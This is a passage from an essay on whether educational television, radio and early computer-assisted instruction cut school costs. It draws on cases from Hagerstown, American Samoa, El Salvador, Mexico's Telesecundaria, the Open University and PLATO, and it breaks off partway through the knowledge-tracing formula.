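If pupils learn about as much from a screen as from a teacher, a school could employ fewer teachers and spend less. Four large projects used television heavily enough to test this, in a Maryland county, parts of six Midwestern states, American Samoa and El Salvador. An hour of television was cheap in some of these places, and the Maryland county avoided hiring some teachers, but the evidence that total spending per pupil fell is weak everywhere. The best evidence is from El Salvador, and it depends on disputed accounts.

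### Hagerstown

In September 1956, Washington County, Maryland, whose main town is Hagerstown, opened a closed-circuit television system that sent lessons by cable from studios to schools. It began with ten subjects for 4,941 pupils in eight schools. By 1960, five studios were sending out 125 lessons a week and reaching 92% of the county's pupils, according to *An Analysis of the Feasibility of the Utilization of Television* (Keely, 1966). The county chose its studio teachers from its own staff. Classroom teachers still had to lead discussion, clear up misunderstandings and supervise the work after each lesson.

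At first, outside organizations paid for most of this. The Ford Foundation's Fund for the Advancement of Education financed the experiment, electronics manufacturers supplied equipment, and the local telephone company offered to install the cable for free. *50 Years of Instructional Television in Washington County, Maryland*, a timeline apparently written by former staff, puts the Ford money at $2 million over six years, which may be too high. The county later took over the whole budget, including $156,000 a year to rent the cable. According to the timeline, taxpayers first complained during the same period.

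Television did change how the county used its teachers. Keely reports that schools combined some classes into groups of up to four times the usual 32 pupils, and that the county needed fewer new teachers than it would have without television. Brish (1963), in *A Message From Superintendent Brish*, wrote that savings from redeploying staff, equipment and buildings were covering the cost of the system. Neither statement includes a count of teaching posts. Even if Brish was right, spending per pupil would have stayed about the same, because the savings only covered the cost of television. The county also used television to offer art and music programmes that Keely says it could not otherwise have afforded. Brish called television "a valuable addition" and rejected the word "substitute".

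The later cost study by Klees and Wells was less encouraging. It put the cost at $0.44 per student-hour and $50 per student, which implies about 114 hours of viewing per student a year, or 38 minutes per school day. Klees and Wells gave three reasons why the cost stayed high. The number of students was stable, so the county could not spread its fixed costs over more of them. Production costs rose. Students also watched for fewer hours, which raised the cost of each hour.

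At 44 cents per student, an hour of television for a combined class of 128 cost about $56. If one teacher supervised the class instead of four, television saved money only if the three freed teachers each cost more than about $19 an hour. That is nearly $19,000 a year for a teacher with 1,000 classroom hours, but American public-school teachers earned less than $14,000 on average in the mid-1970s. Most classes were smaller than 128, and television freed no teachers in classes of ordinary size. Brish's claim could still have been true in 1963, when students probably watched more and sponsors had recently paid for much of the equipment.

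In 1977 the county gave up the cable, saving $240,000 a year, and began sending videotapes to schools. According to the timeline, schools had stopped using television with large combined classes by 1978. Teachers could now replay a lesson for a small group, which may have been better for the pupils, but the large classes had been the main way to save teaching time. The tapes eventually replaced teachers in the studio rather than the classroom. As the library of recorded lessons grew, the county needed fewer new ones, and it gradually cut the television staff, eliminating the last post in 2000.

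### The Midwest airborne programme

Hagerstown could spread its costs over only a fixed number of pupils. The Midwest Program on Airborne Television Instruction tried to reach a much larger audience by putting the transmitter in an aeroplane. From 1961 a DC-6 circled over Indiana at about 23,000 feet and broadcast taped lessons to schools within roughly 200 miles. That area had 15,000 schools, according to Hack Education's *The Early Days of Educational TV* (2015). *A History of the Midwest Program on Airborne Television Instruction, 1959-1971* (Genshaw, 1990) reports that the Ford Foundation committed about $15 million and expected schools to take over the running costs through membership fees.

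The fee started at $1 per pupil per year. To support itself, the programme aimed to raise $2.1 million a year from 5,600 schools with 1.68 million pupils, at $1.25 per pupil. By January 1966 it had 1,608 schools, where teachers were using the lessons with 443,428 pupils. Raising $2.1 million from that many pupils would have taken about $4.74 each. The programme had already doubled its fee to $2 but still ended the school year with a $400,000 deficit. When it raised the fee again, to $2.50, 426 schools left and its income fell, while the cost of flying the aircraft stayed the same.

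Schools had several reasons not to join. They could watch without paying because the signal was not scrambled. Most big cities preferred to support local television stations. Two channels could not fit the timetables of schools in two time zones, especially high schools, where pupils changed classes every period. More than 90% of the pupils who used the lessons were in the eighth grade or below. The media historian Allison Perlman, writing on MediaCommons, notes that the organisers continually overestimated how many schools would join. In 1965 the Federal Communications Commission refused the programme's request for six permanent channels, partly because local educational stations might need them. The last broadcast was in May 1968.

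Even at $2.50 per pupil, a school of 400 paid $1,000 a year for the lessons, much less than a teacher's salary. But the programme aimed to improve the curriculum, not to replace teachers. A promotional booklet that Perlman quotes describes Wildcat Township School in rural Indiana, which could not teach as wide a range of subjects as it wanted to. The booklet said television would let the school's own teachers cover them "with assistance from the nation's best". The school would therefore have a better curriculum but spend more, because it would still pay the same teachers. Genshaw credits the programme with making teachers and administrators less resistant to television as an "enrichment tool".

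### American Samoa

American Samoa let television direct the teaching more than either American project did. Most of its elementary schools were one-room buildings without walls, and a later reading survey found that their teachers read only slightly better than their pupils. The governor, Rex Lee, thought training or replacing the teachers would take too long. From October 1964, pupils spent about a third of the school day watching television. According to Hack Education, classroom teachers received instructions for each lesson on what to do before and during the broadcast and what to say afterwards.

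Studio teachers had to prepare 10 to 15 programmes a week each, and the station broadcast more than 6,000 lessons a year. The territory had fewer than 30,000 people, so the cost of each programme was spread over very few pupils. The pace also hurt quality. Worksheets often arrived long after the lesson, and teachers could not delay the broadcast when their class had not understood something.

After visiting a school, President Lyndon Johnson declared that Samoan children were learning twice as fast as before. But nobody had collected baseline test scores before the broadcasts began. Schramm, Nelson and Betham pieced together what scores they could find for their history of the project, *Bold experiment*, and concluded that the evidence did not show whether television had succeeded or failed, "except that it did not accomplish the expected miracle". Older pupils came to dislike the broadcasts.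 In a 1972 survey, 70.6% of fifth-graders said they learned better with television, but only 23.5% of twelfth-graders agreed.

In 1973 officials let classroom teachers decide whether to use televised lessons, and television became a supplement. High schools had stopped using the lessons by 1975, and by 1979 the studio was making only one series.

Schooling became much more expensive over the same period. The territory's spending per pupil rose from $50 in 1959–60 to $1,041 in 1980, which is about seven and a half times as much after inflation. Schramm and colleagues thought that excitement about television had helped persuade Congress to provide more money. The extra money may have been the project's most useful result, because Samoan schools had been spending about a tenth as much per pupil as mainland schools.

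### El Salvador and the price of an hour

Johnson was impressed enough to offer El Salvador a loan of $1.9 million and a gift of $700,000 for a television project of its own. The Salvadoran government wanted many more children to reach grades seven to nine but was short of qualified teachers for those grades. It introduced television as one part of a reform that also retrained teachers, rewrote the curriculum and told school inspectors to give advice instead of inspecting.

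The project began in 32 seventh-grade classes. *Instructional television in the educational reform of El Salvador*, a report on this pilot stage, found that television seemed cost-effective and made learning gains more equal. According to Carnoy and Levin's summary, the official evaluations showed that test scores held steady or rose while the cost per pupil fell. This is the strongest support for the spending claim from any of the four projects.

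Carnoy and Levin doubted the result about learning. The evaluation had measured pupils by their rank order, which shows who moved ahead of whom but not how much anyone learned. Only about a third of Salvadoran children reached seventh grade, so the pupils were already a select group. The reforms also included teacher retraining and a new curriculum, which might have improved teaching even without television.

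The claim about cost depends on how accountants treat equipment. A studio is paid for once and used for years, so they have to convert its price into a yearly charge. The usual formula includes the interest that the money could have earned elsewhere:

yearly cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the price of the equipment, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the equipment stays in use. For example, $1 million of equipment at an interest rate of 7.5% gives these results:

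| Years in use | Yearly cost with interest | Yearly cost without interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $247,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | $146,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $98,000 | $50,000 |

Leaving out interest makes a 20-year project look about half as expensive as it is. *Educational reform and instructional television in El Salvador* (Speagle, 1972), a study for the American aid agency, omitted interest and some other costs. When Jamison and Klees added these, they found that Speagle had underestimated the average cost by almost 50%.

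Jamison and Klees put radio at 0.35 to 3 or 4 US cents per student-hour, compared with their estimate of 1.5 to 15 cents for television. They said projects had to last 15 to 20 years for costs to fall to a reasonable level. The table shows why: the same equipment costs two and a half times as much per year if a school system abandons it after five years instead of 20. The Hagerstown cable lasted 21 years, but the Midwest aircraft broadcast for only seven, and American Samoa gave up compulsory televised lessons after about nine. Although Hagerstown's system lasted long enough, its 44 cents was still about three times the top of the range for television. Using equipment for longer lowers its yearly cost, but doesn't reduce the salaries of the people who make new lessons.

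### Were the estimates too low?

Carnoy and Levin thought that evaluators almost always understated the cost of teaching by technology. They objected mainly that many figures were "drawing-board" estimates of what a system should cost, made before anyone had run it. Such estimates tend to be too low because planners forget things that turn out to be necessary. The figures for ordinary schools came from actual spending, so comparing the two favoured technology even when nobody intended it to.

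The evaluators also left out things that somebody else had paid for. In one American project, engineers took university courses on videotape at their workplaces, and the analysis ignored the rooms where they watched because the companies provided them. Studies of projects that the American aid agency funded tended to ignore or understate the cost of foreign advisers. Carnoy and Levin argued that analysts should first add up everything a project uses and then ask who pays for it. Hagerstown's system, with its donated equipment and free cable, would have looked very cheap in 1956 to anyone who counted only the county's share.

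Their third objection was that the cost per student-hour depends on how many students watch, which planners tend to overestimate. The Midwest programme, for example, planned for 5,600 member schools and never reached 2,000.

Some direct evidence supported their case. The original cost estimates for a large television project in the Ivory Coast were partly based on untested assumptions. Jamison later reviewed actual spending from the project's first years and, according to Carnoy and Levin, found that the published costs were drastically understated and that real costs were rising.

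The analysts do not seem to have been very defensive about this. Carnoy and Levin wrote their critique on request, for a journal issue that Jamison edited. Jamison and Klees had also corrected Speagle's figures. In 1976 they returned to the project whose costs they had underestimated, in *A cost analysis on instructional television in the Ivory Coast*. In the same year Klees and Wells published their study of Hagerstown, which used actual costs from a project with two decades of records. This was a reasonable reply, since it provided the kind of evidence Carnoy and Levin had asked for, and the Hagerstown result supported their suspicion that television was more expensive in practice.

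Good cost studies remained scarce. Caffarella checked about 300 works on instructional technology and found only 32 that dealt with cost-effectiveness and had empirical or quantitative support. Some school system may therefore have saved money with television without anyone recording it properly, but it is at least as likely that some reported savings were not real.

### The national record

The national figures are much more complete. According to the Joint Economic Committee's 1966 report on technology in education, spending per pupil in American public schools rose from $321 in 1954–55 to $478 in 1964–65, both in 1963–64 dollars. That is an increase of 49% in the decade when classroom television spread. Although the committee took the new technology seriously, it projected a further rise of 38%, to $660, by 1974–75.

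Spending rose faster than the committee had projected. The National Center for Education Statistics reports $1,365 per pupil for 1974–75, or about $810 in the dollars the committee used. The Census Bureau reports $17,619 for fiscal 2024, or about $1,750 in the same dollars. The two agencies count pupils slightly differently, but real spending per pupil is now more than three and a half times what it was in 1964–65.

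Schools also came to employ more teachers per pupil, although White had forecast in 1957 that they would have to manage with fewer. According to the same statistical agency, American public schools had 26.9 pupils per teacher in 1955, 24.7 in 1965, 20.4 in 1975, 16.0 in 2000 and about 15 in the early 2020s. A school system with 1,000 pupils therefore employed about 37 teachers in 1955 and employs about 65 now. These ratios are lower than average class sizes, because they include specialists and because teachers do not teach every period, but the decline is clear. White's forecast failed because schools found the extra teachers. Genshaw cites the historian Larry Cuban's view that interest in television cooled as the teacher shortage eased during the 1960s.

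Television did not reverse the rise in spending or the fall in the number of pupils per teacher, but these trends cannot show what would have happened without it. Teachers' pay rose, enrolment fell during the 1970s, and a 1975 federal law required schools to educate disabled children, many of whom need small classes. Television could have saved a little money every year while these changes added much more to spending. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar districts that did and did not use it heavily, or follow districts' budgets as they adopted it.

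The effect was probably small in any case, because teachers hardly used television. In 1967 the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television concluded that if instructional television disappeared, it would, with minor exceptions, "leave the educational system fundamentally unchanged". Genshaw cites surveys from 1970 to 1981 in which teachers in three states reported using programmes for 2% to 4% of their teaching time. If no teacher had needed to be present during those hours, and instructional staff's pay was about half of school spending, television would have saved 1% to 2% of the budget. Spending had been growing by about 4% a year before 1965, and at that rate the increase would have cancelled out the saving within six months.

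## Where did teaching by broadcast succeed at scale?

Television saved American schools little money because almost every classroom already had a teacher, who stayed after the television arrived. In 1968 Mexico opened Telesecundaria, a system of lower secondary schools built around televised lessons, mainly in places with no secondary school. El Salvador and American Samoa later gave up their own systems of televised teaching, but Telesecundaria still teaches about a fifth of Mexico's pupils in grades seven to nine.

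### How Telesecundaria works

In 1965, 37% of the Mexican children who finished primary school could not enrol in secondary school, and few qualified teachers wanted to work in remote villages. The government studied televised teaching in several countries and adapted Italy's system. A pilot began in September 1966 with 83 pupils, who watched live lessons on closed-circuit television (Navarrete-Cazales and López-Hernández, 2022, *La telesecundaria en México*).

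A Telesecundaria class has one teacher for all subjects, while a class in an ordinary Mexican secondary school has six to eight, one for each subject. *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025) describes a timetable in which each hour covers one subject. The class watches a 15-minute lesson by a studio teacher, then spends 35 minutes on exercises from a printed study guide. The classroom teacher leads the discussion, answers questions and marks the work, with the help of a detailed teaching guide. Pupils follow the same core curriculum as in other schools and earn an equally recognised certificate.

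The broadcasters staggered the lessons for the three grades through each hour, so that one began as another ended. They aired eighteen lessons a day, or 3,420 a year, and the same lessons served every school in the country. American Samoa had made even more lessons a year for a far smaller audience.

Telesecundaria had 1,339,247 pupils in 2024–25, according to the education ministry, SEP. That is 21% of all lower secondary pupils. The Christian Science Monitor's 2004 report *Mexico's answer to tight school budgets* gave a slightly lower figure, "nearly 1.3 million". The schools have an average of 71 pupils and about four teachers. An ordinary school of that size would need at least six subject teachers, and most of them would not have enough lessons to fill a week because there would be only three classes.

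### What the schools cost

Early cost studies favoured Telesecundaria, but Carnoy and Levin thought the studies understated its cost. The estimates for expanding the system rested on untested assumptions and left out donated buildings. This was a serious omission, because in the early years communities often held classes in donated rooms, including sacristies, union halls and bedrooms. Carnoy and Levin also noted that Telesecundaria's teachers had trained to teach primary school and had never studied many of their subjects at secondary level. If such teachers were cheaper to employ, part of the saving came from hiring them rather than from television.

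A later estimate, which Fabregas and Navarro-Sola cite, put the administrative cost per pupil at about half that of an ordinary school. In their own breakdown, pay for teachers and other staff makes up only 34% of the cost per pupil, and setting up the system, including its buildings, equipment and first programmes, makes up just under 20%.

### Effects on schooling and earnings

About 13,000 of these schools opened between 1980 and 2000, in different places at different times. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola merged two studies of Telesecundaria and used this gradual expansion to estimate its effects. They compared 1,164 municipalities where the schools became common with 1,161 where they stayed scarce. The first group had one school for every 136 children of the right age, and the second had one for every 471.

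Children over 15 when the schools arrived were too old to benefit. The calculation therefore resembles Kearney and Levine's study of *Sesame Street*, but it uses the arrival of schools where that study used good television reception.

By 2010, the people young enough to benefit had 0.4 more years of schooling on average and were 8 percentage points more likely to have finished lower secondary school. They earned 365 pesos (about $30) more a month, and their hourly pay was 8% higher. These averages include people who never attended a Telesecundaria, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. They also reflect a system in which, in 2001, an estimated 40% of the classroom teachers had no formal training for the role and some schools had no electricity or television signal.

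The result for hourly pay is less secure than the result for schooling. A simpler version of the calculation, which Fabregas and Navarro-Sola consider biased downward, gives a rise of about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly earnings rise clearly in both versions, though by only 121 pesos in farming areas, compared with 403 in areas with more service jobs. Another difficulty is that the census records where adults live now, and many may have grown up elsewhere. If the schools had caused many people to leave, places that gained schools should later have had fewer young adults, but the researchers found no such change.

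Most Telesecundaria pupils would otherwise have been out of school. Fewer than 20% of the least developed fifth of municipalities had an ordinary secondary school in 1980. Ordinary schools seem to have done more for their pupils where they opened. One extra ordinary school per 50 children added about 1.2 years of schooling, compared with 0.4 for an extra Telesecundaria, probably because more of the pupils continued past ninth grade. But ordinary schools were more often in towns, where families were better off and there were more places to continue studying.

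Fabregas and Navarro-Sola estimate that the benefits of expanding Telesecundaria were at least 3.4 times the cost. That figure depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future money. They used 2% for the extra earnings, which arrive over 45 years of work. With their other figures unchanged, a rate of 5% would lower the ratio to about 1.9. A rate of 10%, which their source for the costs applied to equipment and buildings, would lower it to about 0.9, just short of breaking even. However, they assumed that wages would never grow, which lowers the estimated benefits. Telesecundaria was probably a good investment, but the ratio could be below 3.4.

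### Telesecundaria against ordinary schools

Some Mexican families can choose between the two kinds of school, so researchers can compare how much each teaches. *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (Borghesan and Vasey, 2024) studied more than 120,000 pupils who left primary school in 2008. At the end of primary school, future Telesecundaria pupils were 47 points behind the others in mathematics, on a test with a standard deviation of about 120. By ninth grade they were 28 points ahead. In Spanish, they went from 51 points behind to 8 points behind.

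Pupils who choose Telesecundaria may differ from others in ways that affect their progress. To account for this, Borghesan and Vasey used how much closer or farther each pupil's nearest Telesecundaria was than the nearest ordinary school. Pupils are more likely to attend a Telesecundaria if it is closer, and they argue that this difference in distance is otherwise largely unrelated to how fast pupils learn. They estimate that a year in Telesecundaria instead of an ordinary school would raise the average pupil's scores by 0.36 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Spanish. The pupils most likely to attend gained less, and some gained nothing.

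Telesecundaria pupils had one general teacher instead of a team of specialists, yet on average they learned more than pupils who had the specialists. This is better evidence that broadcasts can replace specialist teachers than a trial of technology as a supplement can provide.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to television. Navarrete-Cazales and López-Hernández write that after a reform in the mid-2000s, new teaching materials freed classes from the broadcast timetable. The pupils in Borghesan and Vasey's study started secondary school after this change. The broadcasts have continued, and Aprende.mx (2025), the official producer of educational programmes, reported 157,544 transmissions in 2024, more than it had planned, because it had reorganised the Telesecundaria schedule. But the gains may have come as much from the printed guides, or from having one teacher who knew every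 pupil, as from the lessons on screen.

A national evaluation in 2017 ranked Telesecundaria last among the types of school it tested in both language and mathematics. Three-quarters of Telesecundaria pupils lived in very deprived areas, compared with less than 30% of pupils in ordinary schools, so they could have made good progress despite the low ranking. Still, the ranking is somewhat hard to reconcile with a study in which Telesecundaria pupils had overtaken their peers in mathematics by ninth grade, though that study followed a single year group and used a different test.

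### The Open University

Britain's Open University admitted its first students in 1971. It required no entrance qualifications, and most students were adults who studied part-time. The BBC broadcast the university's television and radio programmes, but students spent much more of their time on printed course books that came by post. Tutors marked their assignments and held local classes, and each course ended with an examination.

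Full-time academics wrote the courses in teams. According to Rumble, this cost more than hiring outside authors, but Walter Perry, the first vice-chancellor, thought the results were better. Writing courses this way also meant the university needed many students to share the cost of each one.

The economist Leslie Wagner calculated in the 1970s that the university produced a graduate for roughly half what a conventional university spent. Laidlaw and Layard (1974) found that this saving came mostly from large introductory courses. It was doubtful for advanced courses, which cost almost as much to prepare but had few students.

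Wagner's choice of measure matters because part-time students often drop out. Suppose a conventional university spends £3,000 on each student who enters and 90% of them graduate, while a distance university spends £1,000 and 50% graduate. The distance university then spends a third as much per entrant, but three-fifths as much per graduate (£2,000 against £3,333).

Carnoy and Levin objected that comparing cost per degree treats all degrees as equal. They doubted that an Open University degree would be worth as much to its holder as one from Oxford, Cambridge or one of the big civic universities. Students on a campus also spend much of their time with each other and with academics, which may be part of what employers value. Many of the first Open University students were schoolteachers who received credit for their earlier training, so the university had less to teach them. These are good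 reasons to distrust an exact ratio of costs. But many Open University students had jobs and families and could not have moved to a campus, so their alternative was often no degree.

Broadcasting was cheap for the university partly because the BBC charged it only the marginal cost of using an existing network. Rumble warns that a country without such an arrangement should not expect similar costs. Making the programmes was still expensive. Rumble cites an estimate that an hour of broadcast-quality television could cost $50,000 or more in 1980 prices, while a simple video recording could cost as little as $160.

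Recordings gradually replaced broadcasts. Audio cassettes were cheaper than radio for courses with fewer than about 1,000 students, and students could stop and replay them. Video cassettes had the same advantages on smaller courses. The BBC showed the last of the university's course programmes in 2006, by which time students could get the material on disc or online. The university carried on without broadcasts, so the success of its courses evidently did not depend on them.

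### Radio lessons that ask questions

In the mid-1970s a Stanford team developed radio mathematics lessons for Nicaraguan primary schools in which children had to do something every few seconds, whereas pupils usually just listen to a radio lesson. A voice on the radio asked a question, paused while the class answered aloud, and then gave the right answer. After about half an hour the classroom teacher took over with further exercises. The method became known as interactive radio instruction, although the broadcast was the same whatever the children answered.

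In *Improving elementary mathematics education in Nicaragua* (1981), Jamison, Searle and colleagues randomly assigned first-grade classes to radio lessons, textbooks or neither. Textbooks raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation. Radio lessons raised them by about 1.5 standard deviations, enough to lift a median child to the 93rd percentile. That is far more than almost anything else in this field has achieved.

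There are two reasons to expect smaller gains from radio elsewhere. Some of the researchers had worked on the project, and Carnoy and Levin worried about that kind of closeness. The children in the comparison group also had very little to learn from, since many classes had no textbooks. But the classes were chosen at random, and even a third of the effect would be large.

The lessons were also cheap. A half-hour broadcast on each of 150 school days comes to 75 hours a year, which would cost between 26 cents and $3 per child at the 0.35 to 4 cents per student-hour that Jamison and Klees estimated for radio. Nicaragua still paid the teacher who sat with the class, so the radio lessons improved the schooling without reducing its cost. Other countries later used the method to teach English and science as well as mathematics.

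### Lessons by satellite in China and Ghana

In the 2000s China used satellites to send lessons by accomplished city teachers to rural schools, as part of a programme that also gave the schools computers. Bianchi, Lu and Song compared children in places that the programme reached at different times. They found, according to Borghesan and Vasey, that it raised scores by 0.18 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Chinese, seven to ten years later. It also improved people's job prospects. The lasting gains in scores are impressive because effects on test scores often fade within a year or two. The study cannot separate the effect of the televised teachers from that of the computers.

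Johnston and Ksoll (2017) ran a randomised trial in Ghana in which teachers in an Accra studio gave live lessons to rural primary schools by satellite. The pupils could see and speak to the studio teacher. Their scores improved by an amount that Borghesan and Vasey describe as similar to what they found for Telesecundaria.

Both programmes added to what schools already had. The Chinese schools kept their teachers, and each Ghanaian school needed equipment to receive the lessons and send back the pupils' voices. Live teaching also reduces broadcasting's economies of scale, because a studio teacher who takes questions can attend to only a limited number of classrooms at once.

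### What the broadcasts depended on

None of these programmes relied on broadcasts alone. The school systems kept an adult in the room, and the Open University employed tutors. A study in Pakistan suggests that this support was important. Beg and colleagues (2022) tested videos by highly effective teachers and found that pupils' results improved when their own teachers used the videos in lessons, but not when pupils used the technology without a teacher's involvement.

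Much of the teaching in Telesecundaria and the Open University was in print, because students need time to practise and a broadcast runs at a fixed pace. Both systems also led to a recognised qualification, which gave students a reason to finish. The qualification may also explain some of the higher earnings in Mexico, where Telesecundaria pupils received the same certificate as other pupils.

The largest difference from the American projects was what students would have had without the broadcasts. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola note that studies in rich countries often find that students learn less when technology replaces good in-person teaching. In poorer countries, the alternative is more often an absent or badly trained teacher, or no school. IIES's *EdTech boosts learning only when paired with strong pedagogy* (2025), which introduces a review of research in poorer countries, also treats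 technology as a way of delivering teaching and lists what it replaces among the factors that determine whether it works. The review, by Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025) in *Education Technology*, advises governments against buying hardware before deciding how to use it, an approach that has "consistently failed".

### Wider access and lower cost

Telesecundaria provided secondary schooling at perhaps half the usual price. Whether television made Mexican education cheaper depends on which pupils attended. Suppose a region has 1,000 children of secondary-school age. Ordinary schools teach 800 of them at $1,000 each, and the other 200 are not in school. A television school costs $500 per pupil.

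| What the region does | Pupils in school | Total spending | Spending per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | $800,000 | $1,000 |
| Opens television schools for the other 200 | 1,000 | $900,000 | $900 |
| Opens ordinary schools for the other 200 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Moves 200 existing pupils to television schools | 800 | $700,000 | $875 |

If the region opens television schools for children who have no school, its total spending rises by $100,000. Spending per pupil falls by 10%, but only because the new places cost less than the existing ones. Spending on the original 800 pupils does not change. Total spending would fall only if pupils moved from ordinary schools to television schools.

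Mexico's television schools, the Telesecundarias, mostly added to ordinary schools rather than replacing them. When they opened in farming areas, enrolment in ordinary schools did not fall. In more developed areas, some pupils may have switched, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. When Mexico made lower secondary school compulsory in 1993, television schools were a practical way to provide the extra places. They cost less than building ordinary schools in every village would have, but the government might never have built those schools.

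Borghesan and Vasey's results suggest that Mexico could move more pupils into Telesecundaria without harming their test scores, though nobody has shown that this would halve the cost. The ministry's figures imply 18.6 pupils per teacher in Telesecundaria and 14.2 in other lower secondary schools, so the television schools use about a quarter fewer teachers for the same number of pupils. This may overstate the difference, because the figures count teachers rather than hours, and some subject teachers may work part-time. Television would also save less in a city school with 400 pupils than in a village school with three classes, because only the city school has enough lessons to keep a physics teacher busy.

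## Did computer tutoring before chatbots do better?

Unlike a broadcast, which gives every pupil the same lesson at the same speed, a computer can check a pupil's answer and choose the next question to suit. Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who had built some of the first teaching programs, predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* (1966) that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle".

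The forecast was about cost as well as quality. Rich families had always been able to hire tutors, and Suppes thought critics of tutoring objected only to the expense. In another article, *Plug-in Instruction*, he said individual teaching was prohibitively expensive for a society that educates everyone, and suggested that computers might provide it "at reasonable cost".

Targets reported to Congress in 1966 show what people then considered reasonable costs for computer-assisted instruction (CAI). An hour of instruction in elementary schools was to cost 25 cents per student, each console (the screen or teletype a student used) $2,000 to $4,000, and programming an hour of material about $4,000. At that price, 16,000 students would have to use each hour of material to bring the programming cost alone down to 25 cents per student.

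Electronics companies expected a large market. According to *Educational Technology in the 1960s*, experts in 1966 put American sales of educational technology at about $500 million a year and expected $5 billion to $10 billion within a decade.

### Drill and practice

Suppes's team put eight teletypes in an elementary school near Stanford, one in each classroom, and connected them to the university's computer by telephone. Each child used one for five to ten minutes a day. The child typed their name, and the program looked up the previous day's results and printed about 20 exercises on a topic the teacher had already taught. It moved on after a correct answer, and repeated the exercise if the child answered wrongly or gave no answer within ten seconds. If the child failed again, it printed the right answer and gave the exercise a third time, then moved on whatever the child typed.

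Each topic had five levels of difficulty. In adding fractions, for example, the lowest level used only fractions with the same denominator. A child who got more than 80% of the exercises right moved up a level the next day, and one who got less than 60% right moved down. Suppes acknowledged that the two thresholds came from practical intuition rather than theory.

In one six-day drill on the basic laws of arithmetic, the share of correct answers rose from 53% to over 90%, and the average time fell from 630 seconds to 279. Suppes mentions no comparison group that practised the same problems on paper, though paper practice would have been much cheaper.

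Suppes called drill programs "merely supplements" to a teacher's lessons. More ambitious "tutorial" programs would do most of the teaching in reading and mathematics. If a child still did not understand after every explanation in the program, the computer would call a teacher over. Suppes expected this to give teachers more time for individual children, and did not suggest employing fewer teachers. Programs that could hold a real conversation existed only as early prototypes then, because they would have to understand what a student's sentence meant. No teaching program could do that reliably before large language models.

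### PLATO and TICCIT

In the 1970s the National Science Foundation paid for two large demonstrations of CAI in community colleges. PLATO, which Donald Bitzer and colleagues at the University of Illinois had been developing since 1960, connected terminals in many places to one large computer. Teachers wrote many of the lessons and decided how much to use them. TICCIT, from the MITRE Corporation and Brigham Young University, ran on small local computers and colour television sets. Its designers meant it to teach whole courses in algebra and English. Students used special keys to call up a rule, an example or a practice problem, or to ask for easier or harder material.

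The Educational Testing Service, which had evaluated *Sesame Street*, also evaluated both of these systems. Appel and Murphy (1977), in *Evaluation of the Plato IV Computer-Based Education System in the Community College*, found no consistent effect on learning or dropout rates, although students and teachers liked PLATO. Alderman (1978), in *Evaluation of the TICCIT Computer-Assisted Instructional System in the Community College*, found that students who finished a TICCIT mathematics course scored higher than those who finished a lecture course. But only about 16% of the TICCIT students finished, compared with about 50% of the lecture students, so the higher scores may partly reflect which students stayed. In English, where teachers were more involved, the gap in completion rates was much smaller.

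Of the two systems, TICCIT was closer to a substitute for teachers, so its low completion rate was a serious problem. Many students working at their own pace fell behind.

### What an hour at the terminal cost

Early cost estimates for computer-assisted instruction (CAI) tended to concentrate on the computers. Ball and Jamison (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Instruction for Dispersed Populations*, calculated that a system with 1,300 terminals would cost $1.48 million a year, or about $1,140 per terminal, excluding the lines that connected them. They wrote that problems of cost and availability had stalled attempts to use CAI on a large scale.

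Levin and Woo (1981), in *The Costs of Computer-Assisted Instruction*, priced everything a school would need to copy a drill programme used in four Los Angeles elementary schools. The supplier was Computer Curriculum Corporation, which Suppes had co-founded. A room with 32 terminals cost about $100,000 a year and had capacity for 736 ten-minute sessions a day. One session a day therefore cost about $136 per child per year, which is $4.53 per student-hour in a 180-day school year or $4.08 in a 200-day year.

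| | 1966 target | Los Angeles, 1977–78 | Los Angeles, in 1966 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment per terminal | $2,000–4,000 | $3,787 | about $1,950 |
| Equipment per student-hour | no separate target | $1.14–1.26 | $0.59–0.65 |
| Total cost per student-hour | $0.25 | $4.08–4.53 | $2.10–2.33 |

After inflation, the equipment cost slightly less than the bottom of the target range, but a student-hour still cost eight or nine times as much as planned. Equipment accounted for only 28% of the total, and computer-room staff for 35%. Each room needed two part-time aides and a full-time coordinator, who was paid about as much as a teacher. The school also had to pay for the room, maintenance, insurance and lesson rental. Even if the computers had been free, a student-hour would have cost about $3.

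An ordinary teacher was much cheaper per pupil than computer drill. Levin and Woo valued a teacher's time at about $100 a day, or 67 cents per pupil per hour for a class of 25 taught for six hours. The computer room's staff alone cost at least $1.41 per pupil per hour, partly because each terminal was in use for less than four hours a day. Drill may have taught more per hour than a lesson, but a school could not have saved money by moving children from the classroom to the terminals.

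A newer computer that could run 96 terminals lowered the cost of a session by only about 5%, and only if the school kept all 96 in use. In 1970, Jamison, Suppes and Butler had estimated that a daily session would cost $50 a year. Even adjusted for inflation, that was only about half of what Levin and Woo calculated, mostly because the earlier estimate left out the coordinators and assumed more sessions a day.

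Levin and Woo found that schools could afford the programme as extra help with its own budget. Title I, the federal money for disadvantaged pupils, could cover up to three sessions a day at about $400 per child. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Instruction* (1987), Levin, Glass and Meister found that CAI produced more learning per dollar than lengthening the school day, but less than paying for older pupils to tutor younger ones.

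### Programs that follow each step

From the 1980s, researchers built intelligent tutoring systems, which respond to the steps in a student's working as well as the final answer. One of the best known is Cognitive Tutor, which grew out of John Anderson's research at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains rules for solving each type of problem, along with rules that produce common mistakes. When a student writes a line of algebra, the program checks whether any of its rules could have produced that line. If the line matches a known mistake, the program shows the student a message about it.

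The program also estimates whether the student has mastered each skill, using a method that Corbett and Anderson set out in *Knowledge Tracing* (1995). After a correct step, it updates the estimate like this:

new estimate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

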